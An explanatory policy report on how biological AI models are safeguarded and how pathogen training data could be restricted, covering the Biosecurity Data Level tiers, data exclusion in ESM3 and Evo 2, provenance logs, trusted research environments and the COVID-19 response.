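In 2025 Villalobos and Atanasov reported that fewer than 3% of the more than 360 biological models in Epoch AI's dataset, or about ten at most, had any safeguard. They counted risk evaluations, refusals and limits on access as well as data filtering, so probably even fewer models had data excluded from training.

Many biological models do one narrow job, such as predicting whether a drug will dissolve, and may not need a safeguard, so the figure is less alarming than it looks. The most capable models, including ESM3 and AlphaFold 3, tended to have more safeguards. The count is also more than a year old, and the field is growing fast.

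Another analysis, cited by Chan and colleagues, is harder to dismiss because it rated tools by their potential for misuse. It identified 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. It found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy the tool was to obtain, so developers of the riskier tools do not seem to have been more cautious about releasing them.

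One reason may be that developers don't know what to leave out. Pannu told Axios that no expert-backed guidance identifies which data pose meaningful risks, so some leading developers make their "best guess" and voluntarily exclude viral data. The ESM3 and Evo 2 developers, for example, had similar aims but excluded different data.

### Is there a narrow category worth excluding?

The National Academies committee concluded that nobody can identify in advance which data points to remove so that a model stops making harmful predictions but still makes the related beneficial ones. A neural network spreads what it learns from each example across many of its internal numbers, so researchers struggle to tell which features of the training data led to a given prediction.

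The committee's example is a viral vector vaccine, which uses a harmless virus to carry instructions into a patient's cells. Its designers need to predict that the virus will not cause disease. A model that can predict which changes keep a virus harmless has also learned something about which changes make it harmful. The committee therefore thought that developers could exclude data only in large blocks. It expected this to hinder research and considered it impractical, because the best models depend on as much data as possible.

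Bloomfield and colleagues think most of the risk comes from a small part of biological data. Their proposed risk tiers would leave the vast majority unrestricted and put the tightest controls on functional data about certain viruses, such as measurements linking a genetic change to how easily a virus spreads. They argue that a virus's interactions with cells and whole organisms are too complex and noisy for a model to predict such traits from sequences alone. If so, a model trained without the functional data would lack the most worrying abilities but could keep much of its general knowledge of viruses.

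The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because the committee was discussing what a developer should remove from a training set, while Bloomfield and colleagues mainly discuss who should have access to the data. Under their proposal, an approved vaccine researcher could still train a model on restricted measurements, but would face paperwork and delay. The delay could be serious during an outbreak, but Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak.

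The ESM3 results support part of each argument. Removing about 0.4% of the training sequences barely affected predictions for non-viral proteins, so excluding a whole category is more practical than the committee suggested. But the removal also made ESM3-open worse at predicting viral mutations, for vaccine designers as well as for people who intend harm.

The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 removed sequences, not just functional measurements, so their results don't show whether withholding only the measurements would reduce dangerous abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their central assumption needs testing. Several models already predict how well viruses function from sequences alone, and Bloomfield and colleagues write that their framework "would require revision" if models can generalise well enough from such data. The earlier finding that a few laboratory measurements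 improved predictions more than many extra sequences supports their assumption, but it mostly concerned harmless proteins.

A direct test would compare three matched models: one trained on all the data, one without the functional measurements, and one without any viral data. It would measure how well each model predicts traits that stand in for the dangerous ones, and how well it does useful work such as choosing vaccine components or recognising a new variant. If leaving out only the functional measurements removed most of the unwanted ability and little of the useful ability, developers and governments would have good reason to concentrate on those measurements. If the model did just as well without them, restricting them would achieve little. If both abilities fell together, the committee's objection would hold even for a small category of data.

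The answer could change as models grow, since a larger model might infer from sequences what a smaller one can learn only from measurements. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison with models of several sizes. They could start with viruses that infect only bacteria, because predictions about them are much safer to check in a laboratory, though the results might not carry over to viruses that infect people.

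## Which biological data should be restricted?

The Biosecurity Data Level (BDL) framework sorts data about pathogens into five tiers, from BDL-0, with no restrictions, to BDL-4, with the tightest. A dataset's tier depends on how much it could help an AI model gain a dangerous ability. Bloomfield and colleagues, who devised the tiers, present them as hypotheses for others to test. Their rules would cover only data that laboratories have not yet created.

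The framework grew out of a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where geneticists agreed on safety rules for the first gene-splicing experiments. After the conference, more than 100 researchers endorsed an appeal to prevent the use of AI for "deliberately harmful applications such as bioweapons development". The appeal also called for a system to control access to data, and *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposed one. The researchers endorsed only the appeal, although Axios reported that they had endorsed the framework itself. Four of the paper's 12 authors also joined the appeal. The other researchers who endorsed it support controlling some data, but they may not agree with where the framework draws its tiers.

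### How the tiers follow from dangerous abilities

In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) advise evaluators of AI models against relying on a list of dangerous pathogens. Such a list covers only threats that someone has already recognised, and biotechnologists increasingly use parts of one organism to give new traits to another. Pannu and colleagues start instead from the types of laboratory research that US policy already marks for review, such as work that could make a pathogen spread more easily. For each type, they describe the corresponding AI ability, which they call a capability of concern. When the paper appeared in May 2025, scientists had fully demonstrated only one of the examples, so the others were at least partly forecasts.

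The BDL framework works backwards from such abilities to the data a model would need to acquire them.

| Tier | What an AI model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything outside the higher tiers, which means the vast majority of biology |
| BDL-1 | The general make-up of viruses that infect animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus |
| BDL-2 | Certain traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals |
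| BDL-3 | Traits that affect how dangerous a virus is to people |
| BDL-4 | How a virus with pandemic potential could become more dangerous than its natural form |

A virus's genome on its own generally belongs in BDL-1. Data that link changes in the genome to the virus's behavior belong in a higher tier. The controls tighten from managed access at BDL-1 to secure computing facilities for the top two tiers.

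The BDL names echo the biosafety levels, BSL-1 to BSL-4, that laboratories use for physical containment, but the two scales are unrelated. A study of dangerous bacteria might need a high-containment laboratory and still produce BDL-0 data, because all four restricted tiers concern viruses.

The definitions of the restricted tiers are not yet precise enough to enforce. Each tier covers data "reasonably anticipated" to let a model learn certain things, so two careful reviewers could put the same dataset in different tiers. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise the same phrase in US rules on dual-use research as a vague standard for people to apply. They want an expert board to write objective criteria that specify the virus families, the traits and the amount of data.

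### Why restrict data instead of computing power or models?

Governments could watch for large training runs instead. In 2023 a US executive order required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^23 computing operations, mainly on biological sequences. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025. A threshold like this can catch a large DNA model, but it would miss a small model trained on a few thousand well-chosen measurements. Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson needed only a simple statistical model when they used laboratory data to improve predictions about mutated proteins.

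Restricting finished models works only while the developer has the sole copies. Data spread just as easily once they are public, but producing them takes a laboratory, skilled staff and money. Bloomfield and colleagues see this as the main advantage of controlling data. Computing power and code are widely available, but relatively few groups can make the measurements, so a rule would have to cover fewer people.

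Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote both the framework and the paper on capabilities of concern, told Axios that researchers have repeatedly failed to predict what AI will be able to do, and that it is worth guarding against the worst case without knowing when it might arrive. A government can lift a restriction later but cannot recall released data, which also favours caution. But this reasoning could apply to almost any biological data, so it does not settle how much caution is warranted.

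The case for the tiers also assumes that models mainly gain abilities close to what their training data record, and that functional data matter most. If large models could learn dangerous traits from sequences alone, BDL-1 would be too lenient, and governments would have to consider tighter limits on the virus genomes that public health agencies exchange every day. *Build biological data access controls*, published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, argues that data controls could gain meaningful time but that nobody is doing the empirical work to confirm it. That slightly overstates the gap, because some of the researchers who proposed the framework have tested how viral sequences change a DNA model's predictions, though their experiment did not compare the tiers with one another.

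### Three commissions

Suppose a foundation pays for an atlas of 100 million human cells from 10,000 donors. Laboratories switch off genes, add drugs and record how the cells respond. The atlas contains no measurements of viruses, so it belongs in BDL-0. The donors' privacy may still require separate controls.

The foundation would still need to screen the raw sequencing files, which may contain fragments of viral RNA because some donors will have been carrying viruses. The processed atlas should contain very few of these fragments, because standard software sets aside any that do not match the human genome. The foundation could therefore publish the atlas at once and release the raw files after screening. If it later paid a laboratory to infect a million of the cells with a human virus, those results would need their own classification. Data from the other 99 million cells could stay in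 BDL-0, provided the laboratory stored the two sets separately.

In the second case, a company that wants new industrial enzymes commissions a survey of DNA from soil and water. Suppose the survey finds a billion genes, 50 million of them from viruses (these figures are invented). Most viruses in soil and water infect bacteria, and their genes remain in BDL-0. If one viral gene in 50 came from a virus that infects plants, animals or other organisms with nucleated cells, the survey would contain a million BDL-1 genes, or 0.1% of the total, even though the company didn't set out to collect them.

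Putting the whole survey in BDL-1 would restrict 999 million genes that don't need it. It makes more sense to remove the million that do and release the rest, but the company first has to identify that million. Software can do this when a new virus resembles a known one. For an unfamiliar virus, the sequence may not reveal the host, which determines whether the data belongs in BDL-1. If the software missed 10% of the million, 100,000 would remain in the released data. That is probably tolerable, because the sequences would not include measurements of what the viruses do, and public databases already contain many like them. A rule that put any survey with a trace of such a virus in BDL-1 would restrict almost every environmental survey.

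In the third case, a health agency asks a laboratory to measure how well antibodies from vaccinated people recognise several thousand variants of a virus that infects humans. The agency wants to train a model that warns when a vaccine needs updating. The results would link genetic changes to an effect that matters for disease, so the study probably belongs in BDL-3 or BDL-4. Experts would have to judge whether the virus's family has pandemic potential and whether any of the variants are worse than natural ones. The framework asks the lead scientist to classify the work before collecting data, but the laboratory may not know whether any variants are worse until it has results. It could start in the higher plausible tier and review the decision afterwards.

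The amount of data also matters. A table of ten variants gives a model little to learn from, but several thousand might be enough to improve its predictions. Bloomfield and colleagues want the rules to take quantity into account. But under a fixed threshold, ten laboratories could each publish a dataset just below the limit, and anyone could then combine them into one well above it.

### How much of today's commissioned data would the tiers restrict?

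Most of the data that AI companies, governments and charities are now paying for, such as Biohub's cell measurements and the OpenAI Foundation's tumour and drug data, resemble the cell atlas. Berkeley Lab's microbe data would also be largely unrestricted, since data on bacteria fall in BDL-0. Basecamp's Trillion Gene Atlas looks more like the environmental survey and would probably contain some BDL-1 data. No regulator has classified any of these projects, and some may include unannounced work on viruses.

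Preparation for epidemics is likely to produce harder cases. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* lists a knowledge base on "Disease X" among its examples of large biological data efforts. Disease X is the usual name for a future epidemic with a cause not yet identified. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, sponsors the knowledge base. Such a project has to collect information about viruses that could cause pandemics, so parts of it might need expert review.

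In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra of the research organisation RAND calls for "biodata factories" to produce the data needed to cure diseases, with tiered access to the datasets most relevant to misuse. Restricting access can slow research, but if most commissioned data belong in BDL-0, finding cures and preventing misuse conflict less than they might seem to.

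### What is already public, and what counts as new?

A rule for new data does not restrict the virus sequences and measurements that anyone can already download. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports that some experts doubt that excluding pathogen data from training would limit dangerous abilities much, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data.

The case for restricting new data is strong for functional data but weak for sequences. Few detailed measurements of how viruses behave are public, so new ones could add a great deal to what a model can learn. Restricting a new sequence that resembles a public one would inconvenience researchers and keep little from anyone else. BDL-1 may therefore offer the least protection for the burden it imposes, and it would probably cover more data than the other restricted tiers.

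It is also unclear what counts as new. BDL-1 includes protein structures that software predicts from sequences. If Biohub added newly predicted structures of viral proteins to its public atlas, they could fall in BDL-1, even though anyone could make similar predictions with a free model and a public database. The board could avoid this problem by exempting data that is easy to derive from public sources.

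The framework would need a rule for compilations of existing data. A team might gather old measurements from hundreds of papers, correct the errors and put them in one format. Although the team would have measured nothing new, a model might learn more from the resulting table than from the original papers. The exemption for easily derived data might not cover such a table, since careful curation can take years.

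### Ageing definitions, revealing labels and missing threats

Precise rules go out of date sooner than vague ones. Pannu and colleagues cite a complaint that lists of pathogens are "both too specific and too ambiguous", though they accept that lists make a policy easier to follow. Bloomfield and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the Pannu paper, want the eventual rules to name virus families. The two positions are partly compatible, because a family is much broader than a species, the tiers also depend on traits, and Pannu and colleagues were discussing tests of models, not access to data. Still, data on a virus from an unlisted family might be left out of the higher tiers until someone amended the rules.

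Under the framework, governments would regularly reassess the restrictions. Reassessment can correct a tier that is too strict, because the data holder can then release the data, but it can't recall copies that people downloaded under a tier that was too lenient. Starting cautiously and relaxing the restrictions quickly would therefore be safer than starting leniently and tightening them later, though a scheme that restricts too much at first may lose scientists' support before anyone relaxes it.

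Labels and detailed public rules could also be information hazards, the term biosecurity specialists use for information that is dangerous to spread. A thief might use a BDL-4 label to choose what to steal, and the rules would show which measurements experts find most worrying. But a specialist can often judge a dataset's significance without a label, and a labelled dataset would at least have controls around it, which partly answers this concern. The US government already publishes its list of regulated pathogens and toxins, because laboratories need to read the rules to follow them. They do not need to know where other laboratories keep their BDL-4 data, so regulators could publish the criteria and keep the catalogue of datasets confidential.

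A more basic objection is that the restricted tiers leave out toxins, bacteria and fungi. Pannu and colleagues rank toxins and pathogens that do not spread between people below those that could start a pandemic, because the harm they cause can affect large groups but does not pass from person to person. This is a good reason to leave toxins out of a scheme aimed at pandemics, provided other rules cover them, but it does not explain the omission of contagious bacteria, which have also caused pandemics. The tiers may focus on viruses because most of the evidence from data exclusion does. Until researchers run similar experiments with other organisms, BDL-0 should mean only that the framework does not restrict the data, not that the data have been found harmless.

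### Would the tiers have slowed the response to COVID-19?

The World Health Organization (WHO) considers sharing pathogen genomes crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics and for tracking drug resistance, according to *Responsible AI in biotechnology*. The tiers would leave work on antibiotic resistance largely unaffected, since it concerns bacteria. But new virus genomes would fall in BDL-1, and many studies of how a new virus behaves would fall in higher tiers. Bloomfield and colleagues propose an exemption for significant, ongoing outbreaks so that such data can still be shared.

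Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia tests this exemption against early 2020 in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response? (2026)*. Scientists openly shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Within weeks, groups around the world were studying how the virus enters cells. Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to choose vaccine candidates before WHO declared a pandemic in March. Turner thinks the framework might have put much of the functional research in BDL-3 or BDL-4. An expert panel that might not yet have met would then have had to decide whether to lift the restrictions without knowing how far the virus would spread.

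Turner admires the framework and does not offer this as a reason to reject it. The harm from restrictions would also have depended on the type of data. The genome would have been in BDL-1, where registration and monitoring might be enough. Laboratories later shared millions of coronavirus genomes through GISAID, a database whose users must identify themselves and accept its terms, so light controls need not prevent a global response. Delays to the functional research could have done more damage, because vaccine developers and epidemiologists needed the results quickly.

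An automatic trigger for lifting restrictions would avoid waiting for a panel. WHO declared an international public health emergency on 30 January 2020, so a trigger tied to that declaration would have kept the restrictions in place for 20 days after the first SARS-CoV-2 genome appeared. Governments could instead lift restrictions when doctors confirm a cluster of cases from a new virus. That would save most of the 20 days, but it would also lift them for many outbreaks that soon die out.

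If the exemption covers only the virus causing the outbreak, data on related viruses may stay restricted. In 2020, vaccine designers relied on earlier research into other coronaviruses. Some of that research might have been in the upper tiers if the framework had existed when it was done.

Lifting restrictions is also permanent in practice. Measurements released during an outbreak would remain public after it ended, even though the virus would by then be known to be capable of causing a pandemic. Turner observes that open data matter most when the biosecurity case for restricting them is strongest. Governments could ease this conflict by approving researchers in advance and giving them immediate access during an outbreak, without making the data public. But the first cases may appear at a hospital whose staff had not been approved.

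### Other ways to sort the data

*Data and AI-Enabled Biological Design*, a 2025 RAND paper, divides biological training data into sequences, structures and functions. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a 2026 report from Harvard's Belfer Center by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, uses the same division. The division describes the data clearly but can't be used to rank them by risk, because measurements of how sickle haemoglobin clumps and of how a virus spreads are both functional data. RAND's Allison Berke, who led the 2025 paper, later helped write the BDL tiers, which also take account of the organism and the trait.

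Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the US government to create national risk tiers for biological datasets, but they leave the criteria to government agencies. They warn that if each institution sets its own tiers, some will restrict harmless data while others leave dangerous data open. The concern is reasonable, since more than 1,700 biological databases existed by 2019, with different access rules. Their model is dbGaP, the NIH database of human genetic studies, which already matches access to the sensitivity of the data. dbGaP offers a working procedure, but it was built around the privacy of volunteers. Its rules treat a volunteer's genome as sensitive, even though that genome would be in BDL-0, and privacy is no reason to restrict data on a virus.

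NTI sorts AI tools, rather than datasets, into four risk levels. Turner's *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes these levels, and its example of the highest is a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with functional data. The two schemes would need to fit together, because restricting BDL-4 data would achieve little if a laboratory trained a model on the data and then released the model to everyone.

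While the BDL framework would keep openness as the default, the Belfer report argues that stricter and more consistent controls should replace today's open norms. It also argues that uncertainty about which data are risky is a reason to act early. The report treats biological data as a national asset as well as a possible hazard, and recommends that the United States review foreign access to high-risk datasets and consider export controls. The US government already restricts exports of some advanced instruments for analysing cells and proteins, partly because of the data they can generate.

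These aims could lead to different decisions about the same dataset. The human cell atlas would be in BDL-0 because it would do little to help anyone start an epidemic, yet a government might still want to keep it from a rival country for commercial or military reasons. A funder facing a proposed restriction would need to know its aim. If it is to prevent misuse, a carefully vetted researcher abroad should be as acceptable as one at home, but vetting individual researchers will not resolve a concern about national advantage.

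## How would provenance records and controlled access work?

Vetting researchers achieves little if nobody can check afterwards which data they opened or whether the data were labelled correctly. Proposals to control access therefore usually include data provenance, a record of where data came from, who changed or used them, and with what permission.

### What a provenance record contains

In the earlier example, a health agency commissioned measurements of how well antibodies recognise variants of a virus. The provenance record would start with the blood samples and the donors' consent. It would gain an entry each time someone took a measurement or corrected, classified or used the data.

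*Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, a policy memo for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (Judd, 2026), proposes standard fields for US federal datasets. They cover the type of sample, its history and funder, data quality, the analyses already run, the original purpose, and any risks to privacy, intellectual property or biosecurity. Judd wants software to fill in as many fields as possible when a laboratory produces the data. People often leave such fields blank, which is why so few public sequences include a country of origin.

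A spreadsheet could hold all of this, but anyone able to edit it could change an entry without leaving a trace. A hash, a short code that software calculates from a file, helps prevent that. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, so anyone can recalculate it to check that a file is the one the record describes.

The person responsible for an entry signs it with a secret digital key, and others can verify the signature but can't produce it themselves. Each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so if someone alters the third entry of ten, it will no longer match the hash stored in the fourth. The log accepts new entries but no deletions, and outside organisations can keep copies of its latest hash to check against later versions of the log.

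Berke, Kilian and colleagues propose this combination for software that designs biological molecules in *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (RAND, 2026). They would also tie each signing key to a physical device. They consider the technical parts mature because other fields already use them.

A signed record is good evidence of origin, permission and custody, but it leaves other questions open.

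| Entry | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A clinic collects samples | Which clinic, and which consent form it cited | Whether the donors understood the form |
| A laboratory measures antibodies | Which laboratory produced the file, and when | Whether the measurements are accurate |
| A curator corrects errors | Who changed which values | Whether the changes were right |
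| A reviewer assigns a risk tier | Who chose the tier, and under which rule | Whether the tier is right |
| A researcher opens the data | Which account opened which files | What the researcher intends |
| A developer trains a model | Which data and code produced which weights | What the model learned |

Intent is the most contested of these. NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) suggested that signed records of the design process could help companies that make DNA to infer a customer's intent. NTI (2025) described a Biodesign Metadata Exchange, which would pass on a design's origin, editing history and intended use. A stated purpose is useful because reviewers can compare it with what the person does, but the signature proves only that someone made the statement.

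The record can't show what a model learned either. It can confirm that a developer used the antibody measurements, but someone would still have to test the model to find out what difference they made.

A log will have gaps unless every tool and storage system that handles the data writes to it. Bloomfield and colleagues note that organisations often resist this because of the administrative work. They also discuss watermarks, hidden identifiers that could help officials trace a leaked dataset to its source. It is still technically difficult to keep a watermark intact when scientists edit the data or use them in the laboratory.

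### One application, from request to results

A trusted research environment (TRE) is a secure computing facility where approved users analyse data without taking them away. Many TREs base their rules on the Five Safes, a framework that grew out of British official statistics in the early 2000s. It is used to judge whether the people, projects, data, settings and outputs, taken together, are safe enough. Bloomfield and colleagues want to extend it from privacy to biosecurity.

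A hypothetical university vaccine group wants to train a model on the agency's measurements to help choose the components of an updated vaccine. The steps in this example are based on existing facilities and published proposals.

The group first describes its project, the data it needs and what it wants to take out of the facility. Its university signs an agreement that limits use of the data to this project. Reviewers consider whether the work would benefit the public, whether these measurements could answer the question, and whether less sensitive data would do. They might approve the vaccine model but refuse a request to use the data for "general AI research", because they could not judge what the research would involve.

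Next, the facility checks the researchers. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), an NTI report, lists checks that would also suit data. Staff could hold a video call with the researchers, inspect their government identification and look for their publications. For the most sensitive work, staff could ask for grant documents and speak to someone else at the university who knows the project. The researchers might also have to complete biosecurity training.

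After approval, the facility gives the group only the data it needs. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer numerical summaries to raw sequences where possible. That may not work here, because the training data must include the genetic change that each measurement describes. The facility could still leave out the donors' ages and medical histories.

The group then writes its training program on its own computers, using dummy data (invented records in the same format as the real ones). It sends the program to the facility, which runs it on isolated machines that block incoming internet connections and allow only approved software. The log records each run.

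Finally, the group asks to export a table of the model's accuracy, a ranked list of vaccine components and the model. The accuracy table should be easy to approve, but the model would probably have to stay. A virologist would have to review the list, because enough detailed predictions could reveal much of what the restricted measurements show.

Existing facilities have more experience with the first kind of check, because simple rules can often protect privacy. At N3C, a US collection of patient records for COVID-19 research, a committee blocks results based on fewer than 20 people unless the agency in charge gives special permission. Biosecurity has no equivalent threshold, and a single predicted sequence might be more sensitive than a table summarising a million of them. Reviewing outputs would therefore take more time and expertise than in health research.

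### Why the model has to stay

One of the people Carter and Butchello interviewed called biological AI tools a condensed form of the data used to train them. If so, a facility that kept the antibody measurements inside but released the model's weights would give away much of the information it was supposed to protect.

The main worry with patient data is that a model's weights may reveal individual records. Developers can reduce that risk with differential privacy, a training method that adds random noise so that no single record has much influence. But differential privacy is designed to preserve general patterns, and restrictions on pathogen data may exist to protect a general pattern, such as the link between genetic changes and a virus's behaviour. A model can learn that pattern without memorising any individual record.

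NIH already treats model weights as sensitive for privacy reasons. Its *Protecting Human Genomic Data When Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) prohibits researchers from sharing generative models, or their parameters, trained on human genomic data from its controlled-access repositories. UK Biobank, by contrast, lets researchers share a model if nobody can recover individual records from it. Two months after announcing the ban, NIH published its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) to ask how to limit leaks while still encouraging innovation.

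Bloomfield and colleagues would bar the export of model weights trained on high-hazard pathogen data. For other models, they suggest that a facility could specify the safety tests developers must run before exporting a model and the safeguards they must keep afterwards.

Keeping a model inside the facility creates work after training ends. If the health agency wants monthly predictions about new variants, the facility has to keep the model running and review each batch of results. Carter and Butchello describe a similar arrangement at a US national laboratory that has a detailed model of how epidemics spread. Staff run the model when a federal agency asks, then brief the agency on the results. The model needs so much computing power that requests create a bottleneck, and the laboratory has found few journals willing to publish results from a model that others cannot inspect.

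### Can these facilities train large models?

A typical statistical analysis of health records can run on one server, but training a large biological model can take thousands of specialised chips. Evo 2's developers used more than 2,000. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that TREs' track record comes from work other than large-scale AI training. They expect that such training would need special computing clusters or partnerships with the largest cloud companies. They also want the most sensitive work to use confidential computing, in which protected hardware hides data even from the facility's own administrators. Few academic researchers have access to that hardware, and no one has yet solved how to keep data hidden throughout a research project.

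The strain may be smaller than it seems. The largest training sets consist of sequences, but only the top two Biosecurity Data Level (BDL) tiers would require a TRE, and they mostly contain functional data, which usually comes in far smaller datasets. The vaccine group could bring in a model already trained on public proteins and adapt it with a few thousand antibody measurements, which might need only a few chips. A developer that wanted to include restricted measurements in the training of a very large model from the start would still have a problem.

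Model developers may have a more common difficulty, which is working on data they cannot see. When a model performs badly, they usually look at the examples it got wrong. *OpenSAFELY* (Nab, Schaffer and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform for analysing English patient records that does not let researchers view individual records, and acknowledges that this can slow problem-solving. Researchers can use the platform's dummy data to check whether a program runs, but not whether the real data contain a pattern worth modelling.

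### From logging to prior approval

Bloomfield and colleagues would reserve this full procedure for the riskiest data. Each tier listed below keeps most of the safeguards of the previous tier and adds others.

| Tier | Condition for access | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | None | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Managed access | A stated purpose, logs, limits on how much a user can download, alerts for unusual activity |
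| BDL-2 | Accredited identity | Physical security keys, watermarks, alerts that draw on several institutions |
| BDL-3 | Approval of the particular use | A TRE, confidential computing, risk scores calculated as the work proceeds |
| BDL-4 | Pre-screening | Provenance recording inside the TRE, facial recognition |

At BDL-1, most researchers would notice little more than a registration form, and the controls would mainly help investigators after something had gone wrong. At BDL-3, researchers need approval before they begin the work. That is a much larger burden, so the boundary between BDL-2 and BDL-3 may matter more to scientists than any other.

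Some of the proposed tools are not ready for routine use. Alerts for unusual activity will keep flagging honest researchers unless they are based on good data about normal activity. For the top tiers, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest recognising users by how they type and move a cursor, but this requires months of observation for each person. If a scientist joined the vaccine group at the start of an outbreak, there would not be time for this, so the facility would need other checks.

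### Controlling the tool or the design instead

Carter and Butchello's framework controls access to finished AI tools, with stricter checks at each of four risk levels. Anyone may download a level 1 tool. Level 2 requires a verifiable identity and affiliation, level 3 also requires a reason for using the tool, and level 4 also requires a specific project.

A developer can also keep the model on its own computers and let people send it requests through an application programming interface (API). Users then need to pass only the checks for the level below. The developer can monitor requests and keep its safeguards in place, but it can't do either once someone has downloaded the weights. An API can also help legitimate users, since they need less technical skill and no powerful computer of their own.

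The framework depends partly on controlling data. Carter and Butchello point out that a skilled user with enough computing power can train an equivalent model if the code and training data are public. They also count new experimental data as a reason to place a tool at a higher level.

Their framework and the BDL proposal conflict over what should happen to a level 4 model trained on restricted pathogen data. Carter and Butchello would let an approved researcher with a specific project download it under a licence that forbids further sharing, although they mention protected hosting as an alternative. Bloomfield and colleagues would keep the weights inside the facility. A downloaded model is easier to study and improve, but under a licence, someone who passes it on can only be punished afterwards. That seems too weak a protection for a model trained on measurements that aren't allowed to leave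 a TRE.

The RAND proposal applies later still, when someone has designed a sequence and wants a company to make it. The company compares the order with sequences known to be dangerous, but this reveals less about a design unlike anything in nature. Berke and colleagues want a record to follow the design through every tool used, so that the company can see how it was designed. For the vaccine group, the TRE's log would cover the model's training, and the audit trail would cover the vaccine components designed with it.

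Berke and colleagues think the main obstacles are organisational rather than technical. Nobody has set up an organisation to run the shared log, record-keeping would burden some researchers more than others, and few institutions have staff who could review the records and act on them. They recommend designing the governance before spending more on the technology, and want DNA companies to start with a voluntary trial. As long as participation is voluntary, a company can infer very little from a missing record, since most honest customers won't have one.

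Academic career incentives are an obstacle to all of these schemes. Turner, who sits on university promotion committees, writes in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* that committees took years to recognise open-source software as an achievement. He doubts that most would give similar credit for a model released under managed access. A university group would also have to pay to host the model for years. Funders could cover the hosting, but changing what promotion committees value would probably take longer.

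### Experience with secure analysis

OpenSAFELY is the best evidence that researchers can do useful work without seeing the data. It covers the primary care records of more than 99% of people in England. Researchers send in programs, staff check the results before release, and a public log shows every line of code run on the real records. By January 2024, researchers from 11 organisations had completed 59 papers with it and published the code for all of them, compared with fewer than 0.5% of medical research papers generally.

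OpenSAFELY's rules ensured that every analysis was publicly logged by leaving no other way to run one. A pathogen facility could also allow only logged analyses, but it might need to keep part of the log private because some of the code could reveal what the restricted data contain.

N3C shows how quickly a facility can start when institutions agree on the rules. *The N3C governance ecosystem* (Suver, Harper and colleagues, 2023) reports that it went from an idea to shared data in three months during the pandemic. By September 2023 it held records on more than 20 million people, more than 4,600 researchers had joined, and it had supported over 500 projects.

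N3C moved quickly partly because it removed duplicate reviews. More than 230 institutions contributed data, and all but three accepted the decision of a single ethics board at Johns Hopkins University. N3C also had separate contracts for contributing data and for using it, so a hospital could contribute before its own researchers had applied for access. The pandemic gave everyone a reason to cooperate, and a facility for pathogen data might not get the same cooperation in an ordinary year.

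Both platforms mainly protect patients' privacy, and most of their users run statistical analyses, so neither is a direct test of the proposals for pathogen data. Neither Nab and colleagues nor Suver and colleagues report how long individual applicants waited for approval.

### Delays, refusals and who decides

*Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* (2014) surveyed 80 researchers who had used dbGaP, NIH's genetic database. For their first application, 37.5% said that applying and receiving the data took less than three months, and another 37.5% said three to four months. People who had applied more than once reported similar times for their latest application, so experience did not seem to help much. These are recollections from a small group, and NIH may have become faster or slower since.

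Approval is only part of the delay in getting usable data. In *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data*, Learned, Durbin and colleagues (2019) describe spending months on this in their childhood cancer research at the University of California, Santa Cruz. They had to find a dataset, get permission, accept its terms, download it and check its quality before they knew whether they could use it. A detailed provenance record that anyone could read without applying for the data would have answered some of their questions at the start.

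The committees that review requests are often short of time. *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, a 2024 survey of committee members around the world, found that 37% of committees required every member to help process each request, and 41% required a unanimous decision. While 57% received fewer than ten requests a month, 17% received more than 100. For 71% of members, reviewing requests was not explicitly part of their job description, so they had little reason to do it quickly.

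Bloomfield and colleagues report complaints that some NIH decisions seem arbitrary or obscure, or appear to block disfavoured lines of research. Applicants also find it difficult or impossible to appeal. But controlled access doesn't have to work this way. *Data sharing in clinical trials* reports that between 2012 and 2016 the US National Cancer Institute approved 413 of 455 requests (91%) for data from two large cancer-screening trials. It refused requests mainly because the data could not answer the applicant's question, a reason applicants can understand and act on.

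The terms of GISAID, a virus-genome database with light access rules, encourage laboratories to share sequences early by protecting them from having others publish first. The problem has been that GISAID's managers also decide who has broken those terms.

In March 2023 GISAID temporarily suspended the accounts of an international group of scientists who had analysed genetic data from the Wuhan market linked to early COVID-19 cases. Chinese researchers had uploaded the data, and GISAID said the group had broken its rules by publishing its analysis ahead of them. The group said it had followed the rules and had offered to collaborate. GISAID was accusing the scientists while also controlling their access to a database they needed for other work. An independent appeal could have separated the question of access from the dispute over credit, though it would not have settled that dispute.

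### Would the rules favour rich institutions?

A small laboratory may have nobody to spare for completing applications and securing its computers, work that a large university can employ staff to do. Since January 2025, researchers who want NIH's controlled genetic data have had to attest that their institution's computer systems meet a much stricter federal security standard, according to COGR, an association of US research institutions. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) warns that complex, costly or slow procedures put early-career researchers and poorer institutions at a disadvantage, and has asked NIH to assess its approval times and the cost of access.

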